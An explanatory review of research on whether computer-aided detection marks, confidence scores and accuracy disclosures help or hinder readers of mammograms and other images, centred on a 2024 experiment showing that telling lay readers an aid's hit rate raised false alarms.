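# Does explaining a computer-aided detection system make its users decide worse in visual search?

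## What does a detection aid show its user, and how are the user's decisions scored?

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks places in an image that may contain a target, such as a tumour in a scan or a fault in a machine part, and leaves the decision to a person. In breast screening, its best-known use, a radiologist might open a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) on which the software has drawn one red box around a pale patch. The radiologist must either call the woman back for more tests or send her a normal result. The box may surround a cancer or harmless tissue, and there may also be a cancer outside it.

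Regulators and many researchers want such an aid to show more than the box, such as how often it is right or why it picked that patch. Whether the extra information improves the radiologist's choice depends on what the aid shows, who reads it, and whether the aid is right about the image. The best-known result is from *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search* (Kunar, Montana and Watson, 2024), which found that people raised more false alarms when they knew how accurate the aid was. Participants saw no reasons for the boxes, so the experiment cannot establish how reasons would affect their decisions.

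### Finding a target and judging one already in view

Visual search means looking through a scene for something that may or may not be there. The reader is the person who searches and decides, whether an expert or a lay volunteer. A reader can fail because their eyes never land on the target, which *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* notes makes recognition and decision impossible. A reader can also look straight at an abnormality and not report it, which *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* says happens often in radiology. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* summarises eye-tracking work that attributes more than a third of radiologists' missed cancers to incomplete search.

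The reader also has to decide when to stop searching, since failing to find a target never proves that an image has none. Kunar and colleagues use a model by the vision researchers Jeremy Wolfe and Michael Van Wert that has two separate thresholds. The quitting threshold is how long a reader searches before concluding that nothing is there. The response threshold is how much evidence a reader needs before reporting a target. Prevalence, the share of images that contain a target, affects both. When targets are rare, people tend to quit early. In one set of experiments, the detection rate fell from about 93% to 70% as prevalence dropped from 50% to 1%. Prevalence is even lower in cancer screening. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers for every 1,000 women screened in North America.

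Classification is the step after search, when a reader judges what a suspicious area is. A dermatologist judging a photograph of one mole doesn't have to search for it, because it is already in the middle of the frame. An aid can sway that judgement, but it cannot draw the dermatologist's eyes to an overlooked area or away from one. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) separates the two tasks in its rules. Its guidance on testing detection aids, *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), covers software that directs attention to parts of an image and excludes software for computer-assisted diagnosis. Some of the research on explanations concerns classification only, so it provides evidence about how readers weigh a suspicious area but little about areas they never looked at.

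### What an aid can disclose

The simplest aids show only marks on the image. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* (Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues, 2026) followed 24,427 screening mammograms read with Transpara, a commercial aid. Transpara places a diamond on suspicious calcifications (specks of calcium) and a circle on soft-tissue findings, with up to two marks per view. The FDA lists the size, outline and number of marks among the factors that may affect a reader's performance, along with whether the marks appear from the start or only after a first unaided look.

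Accuracy disclosure adds a statement of how often the aid is right overall. This can be measured in several ways, and a user who knew only one of the figures would have an incomplete idea of the aid's accuracy. For example, among women with no earlier breast surgery or biopsy clip, the examinations that Transpara rated as intermediate or elevated risk included 92% of the cancers, but only 2.2% of those examinations contained a cancer.

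A figure that is accurate on average may also be wrong for a particular patient. Transpara's maker tells users to expect 167 cancers per 1,000 examinations in the elevated category. Ambinder and colleagues found 136 per 1,000 in women without surgery or clips, and about 50 per 1,000 in women with either.

A confidence value is narrower and gives the aid's stated certainty about one case or one mark. Transpara, for example, gives each examination a score from 1 to 98. Such a score is easy to misread. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, 2026) explains that it expresses how strongly the model favours an answer, and that a model can strongly favour a wrong answer. Estimating how far to trust the answer takes a further step, such as comparing the outputs of several independently trained networks.

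An explanation is information about why the aid gave its advice on a particular image. *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, a set of principles the FDA drew up with the Canadian and British regulators, defines transparency as clear communication of appropriate information about a device, including its performance and, when available, its "logic", meaning how it reached an output. This definition groups explanations with accuracy figures, but there is good reason to separate them, because an explanation changes with the image and could in principle help the reader work out which box to doubt, while an overall accuracy figure is the same for every image and can't.

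The most common explanation in radiology is the heatmap, a colour overlay marking the image areas that most influenced the aid's output. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced one widely used method. An image-recognition network condenses a picture into a stack of small grids, each recording where a visual feature occurs. The method calculates how much the score for a given answer, such as "cancer", would change if each grid's values changed. It then weights the grids by that influence, adds them up, sets negative totals to zero and stretches the result over the picture.

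In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe, the heatmap is coarse because the final grid measures 14 by 14 cells. It also leaves out whatever counted against the answer. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) criticize heatmaps for showing where a model focused but not what it focused on there.

Other explanations try to supply the "what". An aid can show similar cases, or pieces of them, so the reader can compare the new image with examples whose answer is known. It can give written reasons, which models that handle both text and images now produce alongside their predictions. It can also draw a box around its evidence. A box in a detection system is normally the advice itself ("look here"), but it serves as an explanation when the advice is a verdict on the whole image and the box marks the part on which the verdict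 is based.

None of these is guaranteed to reflect what the software computed. Durak and colleagues distinguish a plausible explanation, which matches what a clinician would expect, from a faithful one, which reflects the model's computation. A heatmap centred on the tumour is plausible but may be unfaithful, and the reader cannot tell from the heatmap whether it is faithful.

### Scoring the reader

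A yes-or-no decision about whether an image contains a target has four possible outcomes. If a target is present, reporting it is a hit and failing to report it is a miss. If there is no target, reporting one is a false alarm and reporting none is a correct rejection. The hit rate is the share of images with a target in which the reader reports one, and the false-alarm rate is the share of images without a target in which the reader reports one.

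Neither rate means much alone. Someone who says yes to everything has a perfect hit rate. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for such tasks, therefore combines the two rates into one number for skill and another for willingness to say yes:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0, 75% becomes about 0.67 and 10% becomes about −1.28. The theory assumes that every image produces some amount of evidence in the reader's mind, usually more when a target is present. Discrimination, or d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the average evidence from images with a target and the average from images without one. When d′ is zero, the reader is guessing. The measure c locates the response threshold, and a positive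 value means the reader leans towards "no". Psychologists often call d′ "sensitivity", but in medicine sensitivity is the hit rate, and specificity is the share of target-free images that the reader correctly passes.

Screening programmes also use two measures that describe the consequences for patients:

recall rate = (hits + false alarms) ÷ all images × 100

positive predictive value = hits ÷ (hits + false alarms) × 100

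The recall rate is the percentage of people whom the reader calls back. The positive predictive value is the percentage of those called back who have the disease.

In an invented example of how the measures change, two readers each examine 200 mammograms, 12 with a cancer and 188 without. Both find 9 of the cancers, but the second reader raises 9 more false alarms than the first.

| | First reader | Second reader |
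|---|---|---|
| Hits (of 12) | 9 | 9 |
| Misses | 3 | 3 |
| False alarms (of 188) | 19 | 28 |
| Correct rejections | 169 | 160 |
| d′ | 1.95 | 1.72 |
| c | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Recall rate | 14% | 18.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 32% | 24% |

The first reader's hit rate is 9 ÷ 12, or 75%, and the false-alarm rate is 19 ÷ 188, or 10.1%. The z values of these rates are 0.67 and −1.28, which give a d′ of 1.95 and a c of 0.30. The second reader has a lower threshold and lower discrimination. A lower threshold alone would have increased both false alarms and cancers found. At the second reader's false-alarm rate, it would have led to roughly 10 of the 12 cancers being found, but the second reader found 9.

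Finding one more cancer would close that gap. With 10 hits and 28 false alarms, the second reader's d′ would be 2.01, slightly better than the first reader's. Because a single hit can change a score this much when one person searches for only a dozen targets, experimenters average over many people. When a reader finds all 12 cancers or raises no false alarms, d′ has no finite value, since z is infinite at 100% and at zero. Researchers then adjust the counts slightly. *Mistaking imagination for reality*, a perception study that uses the same two formulas, adds half a count to the affected cell.

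Positive predictive value also depends heavily on prevalence. Suppose the first reader moves from the invented set, where 6% of images contain a cancer, to a clinic where 8 women in 1,000 have one, close to the rate that Ambinder and colleagues recorded. With the same hit and false-alarm rates, the reader would find 6 cancers and raise about 100 false alarms per 1,000 women, so the predictive value would fall from 32% to about 6%. Predictive values from a laboratory are therefore useful for comparing conditions within that laboratory, but they are poor forecasts of clinical practice.

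### Comparing like with like

To measure the effect of an explanation, an experimenter has to compare an aid that explains its advice with the same aid giving the same advice unexplained. The usual test instead compares readers using the aid with readers working without it, the control the FDA recommends as generally most relevant. A regulator can use this comparison to learn whether the product as a whole helps, but it cannot separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the advice.

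The largest recent evidence on mammography aids comes from a Swedish trial reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026). The trial assigned 105,934 women either to screening with AI support or to standard reading by two radiologists. Sensitivity was 80.5% with the AI and 73.8% without it, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The software marked suspicious findings, according to Lund University, and also sorted examinations into those for one radiologist and those for two. The result supports using the marking and sorting together, but the trial did not test whether explaining the marks would have made them more or less useful.

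In a study by Nicolson and colleagues, the measured benefit of an explained model depended heavily on what it was compared with. Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images, first alone, then with a model's estimate, and finally with the estimate plus an explanation made of images and heatmaps. The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 and then to 14.3. The explained model therefore cut the error by more than nine days compared with unaided work, but by only 1.4 days compared with the unexplained model. The 1.4-day difference was not statistically significant, and some participants did worse with the explanation. The stages came in a fixed order, so practice may have contributed to the later improvements. The task was estimation rather than search, but the same three-stage comparison applies to search.

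*AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, a systematic review, covers 20 studies of AI for bedside imaging. Clinical users saw an explanation in two of the studies, and none of the 20 tested whether explanations influenced clinical decisions.

Decisions also need to be scored separately for cases where the aid was right and cases where it was wrong. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* describes a "white box paradox", in which a persuasive explanation creates unwarranted trust even when the advice is wrong. An overall score can hide this. If an aid is right on 90 of 100 images, and readers follow it 80% of the time without explanations and 90% of the time with them, whether it is right or wrong, explanations raise their correct decisions from 74 to 82. But the readers then catch one of the aid's ten errors instead of two. If the aid were right only half the time,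 the same change would leave the total at 50 and halve the number of errors caught.

Over-reliance means following the aid when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. One source of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself. A score that combines the two kinds of error can improve while over-reliance gets worse. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, cites a clinician study in favour of explanations, but that study's measure of overall performance counted agreement with correct advice and rejection of incorrect advice together, so it could also hide a rise in over-reliance.

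In a search task, the aid can be wrong in more than one way. *Transparency in AI-assisted systems impacts human decisions*, the Psychonomic Society's plain-language account of the 2024 experiment, describes five situations. On an image with a cancer, the aid may mark the cancer, mark something else or mark nothing; on a clean image, it may mark something or nothing. An explanation attached to a mark can help a reader reject a false one, but there is no mark to explain when the aid misses the cancer and marks nothing.

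Yes-or-no scoring can also credit a reader for a cancer they did not see. If the aid marks the wrong place on an image that contains a cancer, a reader who trusts the mark and answers "cancer" scores a hit. FDA therefore includes measures that check whether the reader pointed to the right spot. Misplaced marks are common enough to matter. Ambinder and colleagues reviewed 18 cancers that were found after radiologists had read the mammograms as normal. The aid had rated ten of those examinations as intermediate or elevated risk, but in seven of the ten it marked a different part of the breast from the cancer.

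## How do unexplained marks change a search?

Unexplained marks already change where people look, when they stop looking and how readily they report a target. These changes are the baseline for judging what an explanation adds.

### Lay searchers in the laboratory

Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe tracked the eyes of 47 lay observers in 2012 as they looked for a letter T among Ls. People looked at less of the image when marks were present and missed more of the targets that the aid left unmarked.

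Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017), in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, studied the problem using real mammograms with images of tumours pasted in. They ran five experiments with 24 people in each. In the condition closest to screening, participants judged 5,000 images, 2% of which contained a cancer. Of the images with a cancer, 60% had a red box around it, 20% had a box in the wrong place, and 20% had no box. About a quarter of the images without a cancer also had a box. Participants knew that the box would usually, but not always, mark a cancer.

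The table gives results at that prevalence for two tasks. In one, people looked for a single cancer they had studied beforehand. In the other, they looked for any of eight masses, four cancerous and four benign. The "no aid" rows come from separate groups who never saw a mark.

| | One known cancer | Any of eight masses |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed: no aid | 10.2% | 20.0% |
| Cancers missed: mark on the cancer | 5.6% | 3.0% |
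| Cancers missed: mark elsewhere | 14.8% | 24.4% |
| Cancers missed: aid marks nothing | 25.8% | 16.3% |
| False alarms: no aid | 0.2% | 13.1% |
| False alarms: mark on a clean image | 2.8% | 47.0% |
| False alarms: clean image left unmarked | 2.0% | 32.2% |

Correct marks reduced misses in both tasks. With one known cancer, most of the harm came from images that the aid left unmarked, where people missed a quarter of the cancers. They also gave up sooner, passing a clean, unmarked image in 0.67 seconds on average, compared with 0.93 seconds for a clean image in the group without an aid.

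Giving up early on unmarked images was fairly reasonable, because only 20 of the 3,750 contained a cancer, or about one in 190, compared with one in 16 of the marked images. The absence of a mark was evidence that an image was clean, and people seem to have lowered their quitting threshold in response.

When people searched for eight possible masses, misplaced marks hurt their performance more than unmarked images did. False alarms also became common, especially on clean images with a mark. Kunar and colleagues suggest that keeping several possible targets in mind strains working memory, so people find it easier to trust the mark. The marks also affected how people classified the masses they found. They correctly identified 74% of the cancers they detected on unmarked images, but only 60% of those they detected outside a misplaced mark. Perhaps they assumed that any mass the aid hadn't marked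 was benign.

Comparisons with the "no aid" groups are less reliable than comparisons between kinds of mark, because they involve different people. Groups varied widely, and two that did the eight-mass task at 50% prevalence raised false alarms on 27% and 7% of the unmarked clean images. The group that looked for one known cancer with an aid also judged five times as many rare-cancer images as the group without one, so fatigue or boredom may have contributed to its misses. Kunar and colleagues conclude that missing marks and misplaced marks both make people perform worse than they would with no aid. Their figures for missing marks support this when people searched for one known cancer, but not when they searched for eight masses at low prevalence.

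### Radiologists given wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether training and experience protect radiologists from bad advice. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image is. Each mammogram had a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

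When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists chose correctly 20% of the time, moderately experienced ones 25% and very experienced ones 46%. The radiologists had a suggestion for every mammogram, so the gap combines the help from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones, and their unaided accuracy may have been well below 80%.

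The experiment is also an imperfect baseline for judging explanations, because the radiologists were rating images rather than searching for something they might overlook, and because the interface could display a heatmap. Screenshots in the Radiological Society of North America's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* show this feature. Even with the heatmap available, most of the inexperienced radiologists went wrong. Dratsch nevertheless listed more transparency among the possible remedies, including showing users the system's confidence and teaching them how it reaches its results.

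Experience mattered more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), in which nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall). Of the scans on which the aid had marked something harmless, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without the aid and only 23% with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 60% to 47%, while very experienced readers stayed at 63%.

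Experienced readers were much more vulnerable when the aid failed to mark a cancer. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They judged 60 mammograms unaided while a camera tracked their eyes, then judged the same 60 six weeks later with Lunit, a commercial aid. Lunit had correctly marked 26 cancers, missed 14, and marked harmless tissue in 14 of the 20 clean mammograms.

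On the 14 cancers that the aid had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the aid to 39% with it, or from about ten cancers to five or six. Practice is unlikely to explain the drop, because the aided reading came second and practice should have improved it.

On the 14 clean mammograms with false marks, readers' median specificity rose from 21% to 39% with the aid. It would have fallen if they had simply obeyed the marks. The scores displayed beside the marks may be the reason. The software marked every region that scored at least 10 out of 100, so many marks were only weak warnings. A radiology news report, AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, describes a clean mammogram with two marks scoring 35% and one scoring 10%. Six of the ten readers reported something suspicious on it unaided, but only two did with the marks in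 view. The marks came without reasons but, unlike the plain red boxes in the laboratory, they showed confidence values.

### Fewer cancers found, but better discrimination

An aid can also make readers less willing to report anything. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, studied three radiologists who judged 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. Two of the three read each mammogram separately, and the team then discussed any that either reader had flagged. They did this unaided, then six weeks later with marks and scores from the Lunit software. The software's cut-off for a positive result came from ordinary screening, where cancer is rare.

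With the aid, the radiologists' sensitivity fell from 81% to 75%, while their specificity rose from 67% to 86%. These rates correspond to a rise in d′ from about 1.33 to 1.75 and in c from about −0.22 to 0.20, so the radiologists became better at telling cancers from healthy breasts but also required more evidence before recalling a woman. They missed 39 cancers that they had caught without the aid and caught 16 that they had missed without it, which is 23 fewer overall.

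Al-Bazzaz and colleagues distinguish two kinds of automation bias. In the first, readers move towards the aid's own balance between misses and false alarms, so they make more of one error and fewer of the other. This could be useful, for instance by making recall decisions more consistent between radiologists. In the second, which has no such benefit, readers accept wrong advice and so make more errors of any kind.

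The ten British readers in the experiment reported fewer of the cancers that the aid had missed, but they also raised fewer false alarms on the cancer-free images that it had marked. A higher response threshold would reduce both, so the 32-point fall in sensitivity may not be entirely due to readers taking the absence of a mark as a sign that there was no cancer.

### Where the eyes go

Few researchers have measured how marks affect radiologists' gaze, according to *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (2026), although marks shown from the outset may change the whole course of a search. In the British experiment, readers' eyes paused slightly less often on mammograms with a cancer that the aid had missed (0.44 pauses per second instead of 0.47). On cancer-free mammograms with false marks, pauses were slightly shorter (0.54 seconds instead of 0.56). Hall (2026), in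 *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes Taib and colleagues as attributing the missed cancers to "reduced search effort and fewer pauses". That may partly explain the misses, but the rate of pauses fell by only 6%, while readers missed nearly half the cancers they had found unaided. Some readers may have looked at the tumour and then dismissed it because it had no mark.

Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, found that radiologists' decisions can improve while their search narrows. Twelve radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, with and without a commercial aid that marked suspicious regions and scored them from 1 to 100. Accuracy, measured as the chance that a radiologist would rate a randomly chosen cancer case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen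 healthy one, rose from 0.93 without the aid to 0.97 with it. Sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2% and specificity from 89.0% to 91.1%, but neither increase was statistically significant.

With the aid, radiologists looked directly at 9.5% of the breast, down from 11.1%, and spent 5.4 seconds looking at the cancer, up from 4.4. They did not reach the cancer any sooner, so the benefit seems to have come from examining suspicious places for longer. In RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Gommers suggests that low scores reassured the radiologists and high scores prompted a second look.

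Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe saw the same narrowing in lay observers. It saves effort when the target lies inside a mark, but it makes the reader less likely to notice a cancer outside the marks.

### How an aid can help overall and still cause misses

Gommers and colleagues averaged their results over all 150 women, and the aid was presumably right about most of them. But the 39% sensitivity in the British experiment applies only to the 14 cancers that the aid missed. The two results are compatible if marks help readers a little on many images and harm them a lot on a few.

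Whether the aid improves sensitivity overall depends on how often it misses cancers. Suppose readers lose 32 percentage points of sensitivity on the cancers the aid misses. If it misses one cancer in ten, a gain of 3.6 points on the other nine would offset the loss. In the British test set, where the aid missed 14 of 40 cancers, the gain on the other 26 would have to be about 17 points.

In the laboratory experiments with red boxes, the aid's effect also depended on the task. The aid marked 60% of the cancers in both tasks. When each kind of image is weighted by how often it occurred, people looking for one known cancer missed 11.5% of the cancers with the aid, slightly more than the 10.2% missed by the group without it. Among people looking for eight masses, the group with the aid missed 9.9% and the group without it missed 20%, but the group with the aid raised false alarms on about 36%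 of clean images, compared with 13% for the other group.

In actual screening, the benefits of AI support have so far outweighed the harms. In the Swedish trial reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. Cancers found between screening rounds, which include those that radiologists had missed, numbered 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without. The difference between these two rates could be due to chance, but a large net increase in missed cancers should have raised the AI rate. The trial compared totals, not individual readings, so it cannot rule out that radiologists using AI missed some cancers they would have caught unaided.

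### What test sets full of errors can show

Researchers include many of the aid's mistakes in their test sets because these are rare in a clinic. If 5 women in 1,000 have cancer and the aid misses one cancer in ten, it will miss one for every 2,000 women screened. A reader would have to judge about 28,000 mammograms to see 14 of these missed cancers. Adding more of them to the test set makes the experiment possible. Researchers can then show readers the same images with and without advice to establish that the advice changes decisions.

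Sánchez argues that the experiment with deliberately wrong ratings and the one with British screening readers show that bad advice can sway people, but not how much it would sway them in a clinic. In the first, 30% of the suggestions in the main set were wrong, and in the second, the aid was wrong on 28 of the 60 mammograms.

Enrichment also changes how people read. The 758 mammograms in the study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues came from real screening, where radiologists had originally judged them with 61% sensitivity and 98% specificity. Unaided readers of the enriched set had 81% sensitivity and 67% specificity. The researchers think their readers gradually noticed how common cancer was and became more willing to flag it. The comparison isn't exact, because the original radiologists were different people who could consult biopsy histories and reported symptoms.

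These distortions could make the harm per error look either too large or too small. Readers in an experiment know that no patient will suffer from a mistake, so they may check the aid's advice less carefully than they would at work. But an aid that is wrong on nearly half the images gives them far more reason to doubt it than a clinical aid does. Hall reports a warning from the radiologist Paola Clauser that even experienced radiologists who have grown used to an aid's good performance may not notice when a software update makes it worse. Readers are also less likely to quit a search early when cancers are as common as in an enriched set.

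## What happens when people are told how accurate the aid is?

Kunar and colleagues found that lay readers did slightly worse in a search task when they knew how often the aid was right, raising more false alarms without finding more cancers. In principle, this knowledge should have helped them judge how far to follow the aid. Public accounts of the experiment attribute the result to over-trust in the aid, but the results are at least as consistent with readers partly ignoring it.

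### One extra sentence in the instructions

The researchers recruited 645 adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each person judged 200 mammograms, all originally of healthy breasts. The researchers had pasted a tumour into 12 of them, a prevalence of 6%, using each of four real tumours three times. They chose tumours that an untrained person could recognise when looking straight at them, so the difficulty was mostly in finding them. Participants first practised until they got more than 70% of the training images right, which everyone managed within four attempts.

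Six groups of about 100 people had an aid, which consisted of red boxes the researchers had placed on some of the images. The boxes marked 4 of the 12 cancers (33%) for two groups, 8 (67%) for another two, and 10 (83%) for the last two. All six groups read that a box might surround a cancer or harmless tissue, and that an image with a cancer might have no box. One group in each pair also read the rate, in a sentence saying that the box "will highlight the cancer 83% of the time", or 33% or 67%. A seventh group of 44 people had no aid, and their instructions didn't mention one.

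The informed groups saw no reasons for the boxes, so the experiment tested accuracy disclosure alone.

### More false alarms and the same number of misses

People missed fewer cancers when the aid marked more of them, whether or not they were told the rate. Telling people the rate had no detectable effect on misses, but it affected the other five measures. In the table, the p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if telling people the rate had no effect. Partial eta squared is the share of the variation between people explained by telling them the rate, after excluding variation due to the aid's accuracy.

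| Measure | Informed groups compared with uninformed | p | Partial eta squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses | no difference | 0.90 | below 0.001 |
| False alarms | more | 0.002 | 0.017 |
| d′ | lower | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Response threshold (c) | lower | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Recall rate | higher | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| Positive predictive value | lower | 0.003 | 0.02 |

The sentence had a small effect, accounting for at most 2% of the variation on any measure. The five differences are also much less independent than they look, because extra false alarms are enough to lower d′, c and the predictive value and to raise the recall rate, as with the two invented readers who found the same number of cancers. The harms listed in the abstract are therefore different measures of one finding, extra false alarms.

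Informed people raised more false alarms than uninformed people, and the difference was larger and better supported with the 67% aid than with the 33% aid. With the 67% aid, the difference was 0.45 standard deviations (p = 0.002), so if the scores follow a bell curve, the average informed person raised more false alarms than about two-thirds of the uninformed group. With the 33% aid, it was 0.32 standard deviations (p = 0.02). Kunar and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a real difference and no difference. The factor was about 16 to 1 in favour of a difference for the 67% aid, but only 1.7 to 1 for the 33% aid, which they class as anecdotal evidence.

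With the 83% aid, the sentence had no effect on false alarms. The article misprints the t value for this result as 3.18, which would normally indicate a strong effect, but it also reports a p-value of 0.85 and a difference of 0.03 standard deviations. With about 100 people in each group, a difference that small corresponds to a t value of roughly 0.2. The 3.18 was probably copied from the recall-rate result for the 67% aid, which has the same t value. The Bayes factor for the 83% aid favours no difference by about 6 to 1, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the misprint.

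The most accurate aid in the experiment was the one for which disclosing its accuracy did no measurable harm. This affects how the result applies to medicine, because a clinic would want an aid that finds most cancers.

### Compared with having no aid at all

Kunar and colleagues also compared each of the six aided groups with the unaided group on all six measures. Because they ran so many tests, they counted a difference as significant only if its p-value was below 0.008. The uninformed groups differed significantly from the unaided group in 7 of 18 tests, and the informed groups in 1 of 18. At the usual cut-off of 0.05, the counts would be 12 and 4.

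The differences mostly favoured the uninformed groups. The uninformed groups with the 33% and 67% aids both had a higher predictive value than people without an aid, and the group with the 33% aid also raised fewer false alarms and recalled fewer women. The informed group with the 67% aid was almost indistinguishable from people without an aid, with p-values between 0.77 and 0.90 on all six measures. The only significant difference for an informed group was a higher d′ with the 83% aid, which the uninformed group with that aid also had.

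Telling people how accurate the aid was therefore did more to remove its benefit than to cause harm. People who knew its accuracy did worse than people who used the same aid without knowing it, but they did not do significantly worse than people working without the aid in any of the 18 tests.

Part of that benefit came from greater caution. Uninformed people with the 33% aid needed more evidence before reporting a cancer than unaided people did, but their d′, which measures how well they could tell cancers from healthy tissue, was not significantly different.

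It's also odd that the least accurate aid reduced false alarms, and Kunar and colleagues call their comparisons with the unaided group surprising. Red boxes had increased false alarms in their 2017 experiments. The unaided group in the 2024 experiment had fewer than 50 people. If it happened to include people unusually prone to false alarms, the uninformed groups would look better than they were. The comparison between informed and uninformed groups doesn't have this weakness, because it involves about 600 people and excludes the unaided group.

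### Over-trust or under-use?

Kunar and colleagues offer two explanations. People who know the aid's accuracy may trust it too much and accept its boxes even against their own judgement. Alternatively, people who learn that an aid often fails may stop using it. The researchers measured neither trust nor use, and say they can't tell which explanation is right.

The publicity was less cautious. The University of Warwick's *AI overreliance results in less accurate cancer diagnosis*, a press release about the experiment, attributes the result to over-reliance and describes the informed participants as "much less likely to correctly identify cancer", although they identified as many cancers as the uninformed participants did. The release also reports a decrease in recalled women who had cancer, but only their share of all recalled women fell. In the Psychonomic Society's account, the researchers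 themselves say that the disclosure leads to over-reliance.

Trusting the boxes too much should make people overlook more of the cancers that have no box or a box in the wrong place. Total misses did not change, but this is weaker evidence against over-trust than it seems. With the 83% aid, only 2 of the 12 cancers lacked a correct box, so missing 20 percentage points more of these would have raised informed people's overall miss rate by only about 3 points. With the 33% aid, 8 cancers lacked a correct box and a change would have been easier to see, but people who have just read that an aid finds a third of cancers are unlikely to trust it too much.

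False alarms provide a better test. In all six aided groups, 47 of the 188 clean images had a box, so people who over-trusted the aid had the same number of chances to be misled. People told "83%" raised no extra false alarms, even though they had the most reason to trust the boxes and so should have raised the most. Perhaps uninformed people with this aid already trusted it about as much as those told "83%", but that would not explain why being told "33%" or "67%" increased false alarms.

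Under-use fits this pattern better. People may decide an aid isn't worth following when told it is 33% or 67% accurate, but not when told it is 83% accurate. Under-use would also make informed people perform like people without an aid, as they did with the 67% aid.

But the boxes still helped the informed groups to find cancers. These groups' misses fell as the aid's accuracy rose, almost exactly as in the uninformed groups. If they had ignored the boxes completely, their misses would have been the same whichever aid they had.

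Informed people may have looked where the boxes were but trusted the lack of a box less. Uninformed people may have taken the lack of a box as a good reason to answer "no", as participants in the 2017 experiments seem to have done. People who know that the aid misses a third or two-thirds of cancers have less reason to do so, and may report a doubtful patch that they would otherwise have ignored. If so, they should also have caught a few more of the cancers without a box. They did not, but there were only four such cancers with the 33% aid and two with the 67% aid.

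Over-trust in the aid should produce extra false alarms on the 47 clean images with a box, whereas distrust of the aid when it shows no box should produce them on the 141 without one. The article reports only one false-alarm rate per group, which combines both kinds of image. Kunar and colleagues published their data on the Open Science Framework, a research archive. If the files link each answer to its image, a reanalysis could test these explanations.

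### What "83%" leaves out

The sentence gave the informed groups the aid's hit rate, the share of cancers that it marked, but not how often it marked healthy tissue. An aid that marks 83% of cancers could also mark every clean image, or none of them. We can work out how often this aid marked healthy tissue from the design of the experiment.

| | 33% aid | 67% aid | 83% aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers with a correct box (of 12) | 4 | 8 | 10 |
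| Cancers with a box in the wrong place | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Cancers with no box | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Clean images with a box (of 188) | 47 | 47 | 47 |
| Boxes that surrounded a cancer | 4 of 55 (7%) | 8 of 57 (14%) | 10 of 58 (17%) |
| Images without a box that contained a cancer | 4 of 145 (2.8%) | 2 of 143 (1.4%) | 1 of 142 (0.7%) |
| Images on which the aid was right (of 200) | 145 | 149 | 151 |

Even with the best aid, only one box in six contained a cancer. Someone who took "83%" to mean that a box had an 83% chance of containing a cancer would have overestimated that chance by a factor of nearly five.

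The figures may also have made the weaker aids sound worse than they were. Across all 200 images, the three aids were about equally accurate. The 33% aid was right on 145 images and the 83% aid on 151, because they treated the clean images in the same way and there were only 12 cancers. Even with the 33% aid, an image with a box was about five times as likely to contain a cancer as an image without one, so people who dismissed the aid on hearing its rate gave up useful information.

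The participants may have misread the sentence, but nobody asked them how they understood it. A misreading would not easily explain the results on its own, since people who misread "83%" should have accepted too many boxes. But other research has found that people are bad at working out what an aid's verdict means even when they have all the numbers they need.

*How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* describes two experiments in which people were told the prevalence of breast cancer, an aid's hit rate and false-alarm rate, and its result for a mammogram, and then estimated the chance that the woman had cancer. In one condition, 5% of women have cancer, and the aid flags 95% of those with cancer and 25% of those without. Of 1,000 women, it would correctly flag about 48 and wrongly flag about 238, so a flagged woman has roughly a one-in-six chance of having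 cancer, about the same as a box from the 83% aid.

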